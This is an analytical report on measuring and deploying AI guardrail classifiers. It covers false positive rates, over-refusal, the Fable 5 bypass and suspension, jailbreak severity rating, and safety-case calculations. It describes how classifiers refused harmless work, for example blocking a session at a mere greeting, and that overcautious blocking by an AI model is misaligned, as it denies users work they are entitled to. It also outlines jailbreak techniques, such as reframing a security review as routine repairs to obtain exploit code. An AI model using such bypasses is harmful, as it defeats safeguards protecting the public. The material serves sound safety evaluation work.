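The two baselines measure different things. Sharma's team reported that adding classifiers to the model increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The total refusal rate, about 1.7%, presumably included requests that the model would have declined anyway. Cunningham's team set the thresholds with WildChat, then measured refusals by the classifiers on later traffic. They don't explain why their version of the older design refused only a fifth as much as the original. The 32% figure is therefore the better estimate of what the new design achieved, although that comparison also spans different models and periods.

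### Why test sets disagree

A classifier's false positive rate is an average over the kinds of request it receives:

$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of harmless traffic in group $k$, and $F_k$ is the false positive rate for that group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of everyday chat, 0.1% of coding requests and 4% of biology questions.

| Harmless test traffic | Everyday chat | Coding | Biology | False positive rate |
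|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat collection | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Live service used mostly by programmers | 39.8% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Benchmark of sensitive questions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4% |

All three results are correct, and they come from the same classifier at the same threshold. The public collection is good for setting a threshold that others can reproduce, and the benchmark shows how the guardrail handles questions about sensitive subjects. Only the live sample predicts how often the service will interrupt its own users.

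A classifier that flags 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat has a refusal rate of 0.1% on that collection, but some of those flags may be correct. To measure the false positive rate, testers have to remove the forbidden exchanges first.

An over-refusal benchmark may not test the guardrail's classifiers. When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the model refused none through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. For Fable 5, the rates were 0.01% and 0.59%. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional production safeguards, so they measure only the model's own refusals, not how often the classifiers block harmless requests.

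Unlike the API, Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, adds written instructions, including safety instructions, to each conversation. On the matching set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time without those instructions and 99.5% with them. The instructions prevented roughly nine in ten of the harmful answers, but with them the model also refused about one more in every 300 harmless sensitive questions.

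### Comparing both kinds of error

*TRACE* defines two error rates for its 18 guardrail models, the share of safe content they flag and the share of unsafe content they miss. It ranks the models by F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error. The safe prompts come from WildChat, and the unsafe ones come from a collection of harmful requests with ten kinds of attack. Three language models labelled everything by majority vote, and people intervened when those three models couldn't support a label with a passage from the text.

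An F1 score leaves a lot of room for different mixes of error. About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.57R}{0.57(1+R) + 0.43F}$$

The ranges below are calculated from each model's published F1 score on prompts. They show the recall and false positive rates that could have produced that score.

| Model | F1 | Possible recall | Possible false positive rate |
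|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 84% to 100% | 0% to 26% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 79% to 100% | 0% to 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 58% to 100% | 0% to 97% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 43% to 76% | 0% to 100% |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 39.9% | 25% to 44% | 0% to 100% |

Within each row, catching more unsafe prompts means flagging more safe ones. PolyGuard, the best model on prompts, might miss 16% of unsafe prompts and flag no safe ones, or miss none and flag a quarter of the safe ones. A guardrail that flagged a quarter of safe prompts would be unusable on a public service. The oldest Llama Guard must have missed more than half of the unsafe prompts, however many safe ones it flagged.

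F1 is especially misleading here because unsafe prompts are so common in the test. A program that flagged every prompt would score about 73%, higher than six of the 18 models. A classifier that caught 90% of unsafe prompts and flagged 10% of safe ones would score 91%. If the same classifier ran on live traffic with one forbidden request in 10,000, more than 99.9% of its blocks would be mistakes.

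Of the 18 models, 14 performed best on prompts and worst on reasoning traces, the steps that some language models write out before they answer. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning traces. An operator who wants to screen a model's reasoning should measure the false positive rate on reasoning, because the rate measured on prompts could be far too low.

### Who pays for the safety margin

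Anthropic argues that a safety margin weakens jailbreaks as well as reducing misses. Suppose a perfect judge would score requests from 0 to 1, and an answer becomes dangerous at 0.7. If the guardrail blocks everything above 0.6, a jailbreak that lowers the apparent score by 0.2 lets through requests up to 0.8, including some dangerous ones. If it blocks everything above 0.3, the same jailbreak lets through requests only up to 0.5, none of them dangerous. But the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests between 0.3 and 0.6 that the higher one would allow.

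At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The figure includes forbidden requests that the classifiers caught correctly, suspected distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor), and most biology and chemistry requests, which Anthropic rerouted by design. It is therefore not a false positive rate, and because Anthropic did not publish the share of each category, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the interruptions were errors. The figure also can't be compared with the 0.05% for the earlier production system, which counts exchanges rather than sessions.

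The average also leaves out how the interruptions were distributed among users. If 1,000 people each have 20 sessions, a 5% rate means 1,000 interrupted sessions. That could be one session for each person, or all 20 sessions for 50 people.

Some evidence supports the second pattern. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his bug report, which describes one such session where the user's only message was a greeting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding software. People who do that kind of work would hardly have used Fable 5.

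Falling back to another model is better for the user than a refusal, but worse than an answer from the original model. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, compares two versions of the same later model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1, with its production safeguards on, scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, scored 60.9%. The safeguards seem to have prevented the model from finishing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise finish. The loss would be smaller for someone writing essays and larger for someone working in security.

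Zvi defends the launch by arguing that the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all of the time. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The argument is strong for most users, who got a better model in the other 95% of sessions. But it gives a disease modeller no reason to use Fable 5, though he could keep using Opus 4.8. The argument also depends on users knowing which model answered, which professional testers couldn't readily tell.

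The effect on ordinary traffic then changed as Anthropic revised the safeguards. In late June, it retrained a cybersecurity classifier to block a reported bypass, and it acknowledged that the new version flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

The August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing and mainly helped people with everyday questions. Anthropic expected far fewer interruptions when users asked about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and more help for clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so professional researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of the work they would want it for.

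In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the company counted a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use. This excludes the safety margin, which consists of harmless requests blocked on purpose. Anthropic's August post on biology had counted blocks in the margin as false positives. Under the September definition, a developer could widen the margin and still report an improvement.

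Total interruptions seem to have fallen for some people. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer. The 60% isn't an average over all users. Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85% is probably the August improvement again, and multiplying the two reductions together would count it twice.

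Developers have a commercial reason to keep reducing these interruptions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

With Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards but pointed to expanded verification programmes. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. This eases the burden on institutions that can prove who they are, but independent researchers and hobbyists may still face the full restrictions. Fable 5.2's refusal rate could also fall simply because the professionals who triggered its classifiers most often had moved to Mythos.

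### Testing the deployed system

These rates apply only if the service runs the classifier as designed. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. They concluded that even a perfect classifier is ineffective if it is implemented or configured wrongly. The 2025 bounty campaign had already revealed one such bug, which let text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

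An end-to-end test sends requests through the same route that users' requests take and checks what comes back. Testers need to repeat it for each route, because the website, the API and a coding tool may format conversations differently or pass different parts of them to the guardrail. They can send sets of known forbidden and known harmless requests, then compare the classifier's scores in the production log with its scores for the same exchanges in the laboratory. If the scores differ, the live service may, for example, be shortening long conversations or using an old threshold.

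The test should also cover what happens when part of the guardrail fails. Suppose the second stage of a cascade receives 5.5% of traffic and times out on 1% of what it receives. If the service lets those exchanges through, an attacker who can keep retrying has a 63% chance of getting at least one unchecked answer in 100 attempts that reach the second stage. If the service blocks them, it refuses an extra 550 exchanges per million, nearly all harmless, which would more than double the production system's refusal rate of 500 per million. Retrying each failed check once would reduce the 550 to about six if the failures were independent, but it would help little during an outage.

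Harmless requests can expose faults that a classifier test would miss. A classifier given only Famulare's greeting would almost certainly have allowed it. He reported that no files or tool results were present, so something else in the session or the account must have triggered the guardrail. He also described the switch to Opus 4.8 as silent, although Anthropic had said it would tell users whenever this happened. Testers should therefore record what the user sees as well as the logged verdict.

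## What should happen when a bypass is found after launch?

A developer who learns of a bypass should reproduce it, work out what it gives attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere, and decide whether the model can stay online during repairs. After patching the guardrail, the developer must repeat many pre-launch tests, because a fix for one attack can make another possible or block harmless work. Anthropic faced all of this in June 2026, when a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls and the company took the model offline for everyone.

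### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Soon after, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

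Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got the model past its trained refusals, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. But the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days. The two sides may partly have meant different things by "jailbreak", since getting past one layer of a guardrail is easier than getting dangerous help out of the whole system.

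Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had meanwhile found another bypass, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

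Accounts of the next day conflict. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

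David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also denied any connection with an earlier dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

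The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched, and that officials were uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and questioned whether national security was the real motive. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how serious the bypass was.

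### What the bypass gave an attacker

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repairs. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

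Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. She thought no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

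This is strong evidence that the reported answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which someone could try on harder code. A flaw that every model can find is too easy to show whether the bypass unlocks Fable 5's unusual abilities. A better test would take flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and count how many Fable 5 finds with the bypass. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe a test of this kind.

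The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. Moussouris described the scripts as tests of the repairs, which is how a defender would use them. But Anthropic's published policy classes writing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block, whoever asks. A script that proves a repair works by attacking the unrepaired program could count as either a test or an exploit, so the researchers had found an ambiguity in the policy as well as a weakness in the classifier.

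Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. That seems right, since testers have found jailbreaks in every leading model. The government's best reply is that Mythos-level abilities justify a stricter standard, and that officials couldn't know in a day how far the technique would extend. That reply would be stronger if the government had published its own tests or limited the order to the few days needed to run them.

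### The patch

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic judges that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

It also didn't publish the number of attempts behind the 99%. Testers would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and more if any got through. They would also learn much less from 300 copies of one prompt than from 300 attempts on different programs, in different programming languages, by people who hadn't seen the patch.

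Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the guardrail before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This favourable verdict came from the department that issued the order, but Anthropic relayed it and gave no figures. It also does little to show what the patch achieved, because it applies to the old safeguards too.

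Amazon supported the redeployment. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She said the guardrails' most important objective was to stop adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Her statement doesn't describe the original report or Jassy's calls. Amazon sells access to Fable 5, so it also had a commercial interest in the model's return.

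The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws and produce the exploit demonstration, so someone repeating Amazon's experiment might get much the same answers from it unless its own safeguards block the request. The patch probably added little safety for those flaws. It would help more against someone who used the technique on code too difficult for Opus 4.8.

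By the same reasoning, the harm to defenders is limited. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the new guardrail sends coding and debugging work to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. A defender who gets Opus 4.8 may lose little on easy flaws, but the loss could be serious on difficult ones, where people most want a stronger model.

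### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was over whether the finding was serious enough to justify a recall, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
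|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works on | It works on one flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

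Assessors add the scores and convert the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy or widely known it is.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. CJS-4 includes a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, while CJS-0 includes getting a model to produce a simple database attack that common tutorials already explain.

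Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if the formula understates the danger. This might happen when a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, is unlikely to be fixed soon, or becomes worse when combined with another jailbreak.

Two invented jailbreaks show why the power to raise a level matters. In the first, an expert spends weeks getting a guarded model to find flaws in hospital infusion pumps that no other tool can find, and only a trusted researcher knows the technique. The second is a single prompt, already online, that helps with many kinds of attack but barely improves on free tools. The scores below assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

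| Axis | Pump jailbreak | Pump jailbreak, once public and automated | Online prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 13 |

The online prompt scores more than twice as high as the pump jailbreak, which could kill patients. Assessors could raise the jailbreak's level because of the flaws found with it, but the rating would then depend on their judgement, and the scale was meant to reduce that dependence.

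Adding the scores does make sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor $k$. With a total score $S$, the risk is then proportional to

$$k^S$$

If each point doubled the risk, the online prompt would be $2^7 = 128$ times as risky as the secret pump jailbreak. That could be true if thousands of people use the prompt and nobody else ever finds the pump technique, but it would be badly wrong if a hostile government found the technique independently. The draft's guidance on secrecy makes this problem worse. A technique that is very easy to find gets full marks for discoverability, but one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can get zero, so an easy technique that someone reports privately could get either score.

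Ratings can also change while the model stays the same. In the example, publishing and automating the pump technique doubles its score. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating falls to zero because scanners can now detect the software flaw that the model found. Developers should therefore date each rating and reassess it when the technique spreads or comparable tools appear.

Comparing a jailbreak's output with what is already available prevents alarm over answers that anyone can get. But one carelessly guarded model can then lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on every other model. If a rival releases a model that writes exploits on request, a jailbreak that gets the same exploits from a better-guarded model is rated as adding nothing, even though the total danger has risen. Assessors also need to agree whether to compare a jailbreak with what rival models normally produce or with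 what they produce when jailbroken.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and so be rated informational. Administration officials believed it unlocked dangerous abilities and would have scored it higher, so the scale alone wouldn't have settled the argument. But with the scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run.

### Who does the rating

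In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe the problems are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

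The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer who scores capability gain at zero ends the assessment before a higher level can be assigned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want a finder to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them and notify every affected developer, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

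Neutral raters would have helped in June. The finder was an investor in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's model, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government was already in a dispute with the company. Even Moussouris, an outside expert, serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

Anthropic now lets anyone report a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't pay for these reports. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected developers. Anthropic's paid programme for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons is much more restrictive, and finders can't disclose even repaired weaknesses without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure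 over Fable 5, not to a difference in risk.

Anthropic has also promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have staff monitor key reporting channels around the clock. It set no comparable deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

The company applied the scale's four criteria to its own tests of Fable 5.1 in September. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work and extend it to other dangers. The bug bounty company 0DIN already uses a rival system, its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, to rate hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. That framework scores a technique higher if it works on models from many companies, according to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Anthropic's breadth axis counts kinds of attack instead, so the two systems could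 rank the same jailbreaks differently.

### Retesting after a patch

Suppose a developer patches a two-stage cascade after a report like Amazon's. These results are invented.

| Test | Before patch | After patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported technique blocked | 5% | 99.3% |
| New variants blocked | 8% | 71% |
| New variants escalated by the first stage | 30% | 74% |
| Saved older attacks blocked | 98.0% | 97.5% |
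| Harmless bug-fixing requests blocked | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| All traffic escalated by the first stage | 5.5% | 9% |

The patch stops fewer than three-quarters of the new variants, so an attacker needs only a modest change to the technique. Publishing only the first row would make the problem look solved. Testers should create the variants separately from the training examples and include whole approaches the classifier has never seen. The person who found the original bypass should also get time to adapt it.

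The third row shows that so many variants get through because the first stage never passes 26% of them to the second. The second stage already catches about 96% of the variants it receives ($0.71/0.74$), and more training could raise the overall block rate only from 71% to 74%. If Fable 5's new classifier sits behind a first stage, the 99% block rate requires that stage to escalate at least 99% of attempts at the reported technique, but that rate gives no assurance about variants.

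Lowering the first threshold would help, but it would also give the second stage more work. In the example, the developer has already raised escalation from 5.5% to 9% of traffic this way, a 64% increase. If the guardrail combines the two stages' scores, the developer also has to recheck the weights and the final threshold.

The half-point drop on older attacks may hide a larger loss. Suppose that, of 2,000 saved attacks, the patched guardrail catches 25 that the old one missed and misses 35 that the old one caught. If 30 of those 35 are very long prompts, retraining has probably made the guardrail vulnerable to such prompts again. The developer should therefore look at every attack whose result changed, not just the total.

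Testers should also run the same adaptive attacker against the unpatched and patched versions, with the same targets and judges. If the attacker changes too, as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the developer can't tell how much of any difference in results came from the patch.

Developers should test for false positives on the harmless work most similar to the attack. If harmless bug-fixing makes up 10% of traffic, the increase in its false-positive rate from 0.3% to 1.5% means 1,200 more interruptions per million exchanges. The best test is to run the old and new guardrails in shadow on the same live traffic and read the cases where their results differ. Anthropic couldn't do that on Fable 5's public traffic while the model was offline, though it could have used programming sessions from other models.

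An urgent patch may have to go live before all these tests are finished. The developer can lower a threshold within minutes and accept more false positives for a few days while it trains and tests a narrower fix. It should also search retained conversations for earlier uses of the technique. The old classifier will have missed many of them, so the search should use the patched classifier and some human review.

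Finally, the developer has to check the patch against the policy. Anthropic's July policy lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so a classifier trained to block Amazon's technique shouldn't block all repairs. Reviewers can test this with matched requests, such as repairing a known flaw, testing the repair and turning the flaw into an attack. They also need to revisit the test set's labels whenever the rules change. In September, Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. That rule would apparently permit much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June, although it would not permit writing an exploit. A test set that still labelled all of the June output as forbidden would count permitted answers as misses.

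## How do the results add up to a decision to deploy?

A guardrail might take expert red-teamers three days to beat. Whether that is long enough depends on who is likely to attack, what they could do with a bypass and how soon the developer would fix it. A safety case is an argument that connects such test results to a conclusion about risk.

### Building the argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The simplest safety case for misuse is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. If the model is capable, as Fable 5 is in cybersecurity, the argument has to rest on its safeguards.

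The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
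3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or reviewing the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with others who can criticise it.

The steps give no pass mark. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how an imaginary developer could calculate one. The developer sets a limit on the expected harm per year and argues that its model, with safeguards, will add less than that. The argument depends on several claims:

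- The requests that red-teamers try are representative of what a real attacker would need.
- The guardrail they attack is no stronger than the one in service.
- They are more skilled than the attackers the case covers, have at least the same resources and have no reason to hold back.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
- The developer will notice rising risk and correct it within a fixed time.

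If one claim in a safety case fails, strong evidence for the others can't support the conclusion. For example, many of the tests on Fable 5's safeguards used Opus 4.8 with a guardrail that Anthropic described as similar but not identical. A full safety case would need evidence that Fable 5's guardrail was at least as hard to bypass.

The case also leaves out the guardrail's effect on harmless users. A guardrail that blocked every request would meet any limit on misuse, so the developer has to weigh the false positives separately.

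### From red-team effort to expected harm

The example covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Red-teamers first try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each tester takes to get one useful answer, then two, and so on. It tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, but lets them keep using those accounts so that the search isn't interrupted. It then adds the time they would have needed to replace the accounts, based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new one. If that takes three days and a tester would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days to the tester's total.

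The developer then asks experts how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work, first without the assistant and then with an unguarded version of it. The guardrail slows the attacker down:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests answered, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make per day with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker makes one request a day and the safeguards add 90 days to the first 90 requests. The attacker then needs 180 days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would give after 90 days.

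The expected harm per year is

$$H = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from each success, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers keep trying. The developer calculates $H$ for the guarded assistant and subtracts $H$ for a world without it. (The paper prints the unguarded curve in its formula for the world without the assistant, apparently by mistake.)

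In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt a cyberattack that does $10 million of damage if it succeeds. The guardrail doubles the time each attempt takes.

| Time spent on the attempt | Attempts per year | Success without assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10 | 3% | 18% | 6% |
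| Expected successes | | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The unguarded assistant adds 3.6 successful attacks a year, causing $36 million of damage. The guarded one adds 0.6, causing $6 million. If the developer's limit is $10 million of added damage a year, it can launch the assistant only with the guardrail.

Most of the benefit comes from attackers giving up. The guardrail in the example doesn't make an attack impossible, so it would do much less against a group prepared to work for two years.

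The formula can also be too favourable to the developer. If the guardrail made each month's work take six months, an attacker who spent six months would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 3% without the assistant. This would imply that the assistant prevents attacks, but the attacker could stop using it and work alone, so the developer should use whichever chance is higher.

Clymer's team also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to respond, so it has time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. But the simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. A widely publicised one probably would, so the developer might have less than three months.

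### How long a bypass stays useful

A simpler model shows how the parts of a guardrail affect each other. Suppose $N$ attackers are capable of finding a bypass. Each spends an average of $S$ days searching, then uses the bypass for an average of $U$ days before the developer detects and repairs it. Then the attacker starts searching again. The average number of attackers with a working bypass at any moment is

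$$A = N \times \frac{U}{S + U}$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Attackers ($N$) | Days to find ($S$) | Days usable ($U$) | Attackers with a working bypass ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Cheaper classifier that is easier to beat | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Faster monitoring and repair | 20 | 30 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Red-teaming finds weaknesses, and the developer fixes them | 20 | 45 | 10 | 3.6 |
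| Identity checks keep out half the attackers | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |

A cheaper classifier can reduce $S$, the time attackers need to beat it. If $S$ doesn't change, the risk stays the same and the developer saves money. If $S$ falls from 30 days to 20, the developer can compensate by cutting $U$ from 10 days to 6.7, because the result depends only on their ratio. To cut $U$, it could use some of the saved compute to search past traffic for bypasses that the live classifiers missed.

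A longer red-team campaign doesn't change any of the three numbers unless the developer fixes what the testers find, but it can still affect the decision by narrowing the estimate of $S$. Suppose the developer first estimates $S$ at 10 to 60 days, which puts $A$ between 2.9 and 10. More testing narrows the estimate of $S$ to between 25 and 50 days, which puts $A$ between 3.3 and 5.7. A developer that would accept no more than six attackers with a working bypass could launch only after the extra testing.

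Faster monitoring reduces $U$. The imaginary developer in Clymer's example updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

The formula applies only if attackers keep their bypasses to themselves. If the first to find one publishes it, all 20 can use it. With the starting numbers and a constant daily chance of discovery, someone would find a bypass after 1.5 days on average. An average of about 17 attackers would then have one at any moment, instead of five. Even if the developer repaired each bypass in two days, the average would still be about 11. The developer can notice a public bypass more easily, but must respond within hours to benefit much from that.

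Fast repair also helps more against some harms than others. If a bypass has the same chance of being repaired every day, the chance that it lasts at least $W$ days is

$$e^{-W/U}$$

If bypasses last 10 days on average, 14% last the 20 days that a long project might need. Cutting the average to two days reduces that share to fewer than one in 20,000. For a theft that takes one day, the same cut only reduces the share that last long enough from 90% to 61%. Repairs may also delay a long project rather than stop it, because an attacker can save their work and resume when they find another bypass.

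Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't solve fast attacks. A month may be a reasonable time to respond to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, but a response that slow would be useless against someone who can steal a company's data in an afternoon.

### Fable 5's several days

In the model above, Anthropic's target of several days against leading experts is an estimate of $S$. If $S$ is three days and Anthropic repairs each bypass after one day, an expert team that keeps trying will have a working bypass 25% of the time. If each repair takes ten days, that rises to 77%.

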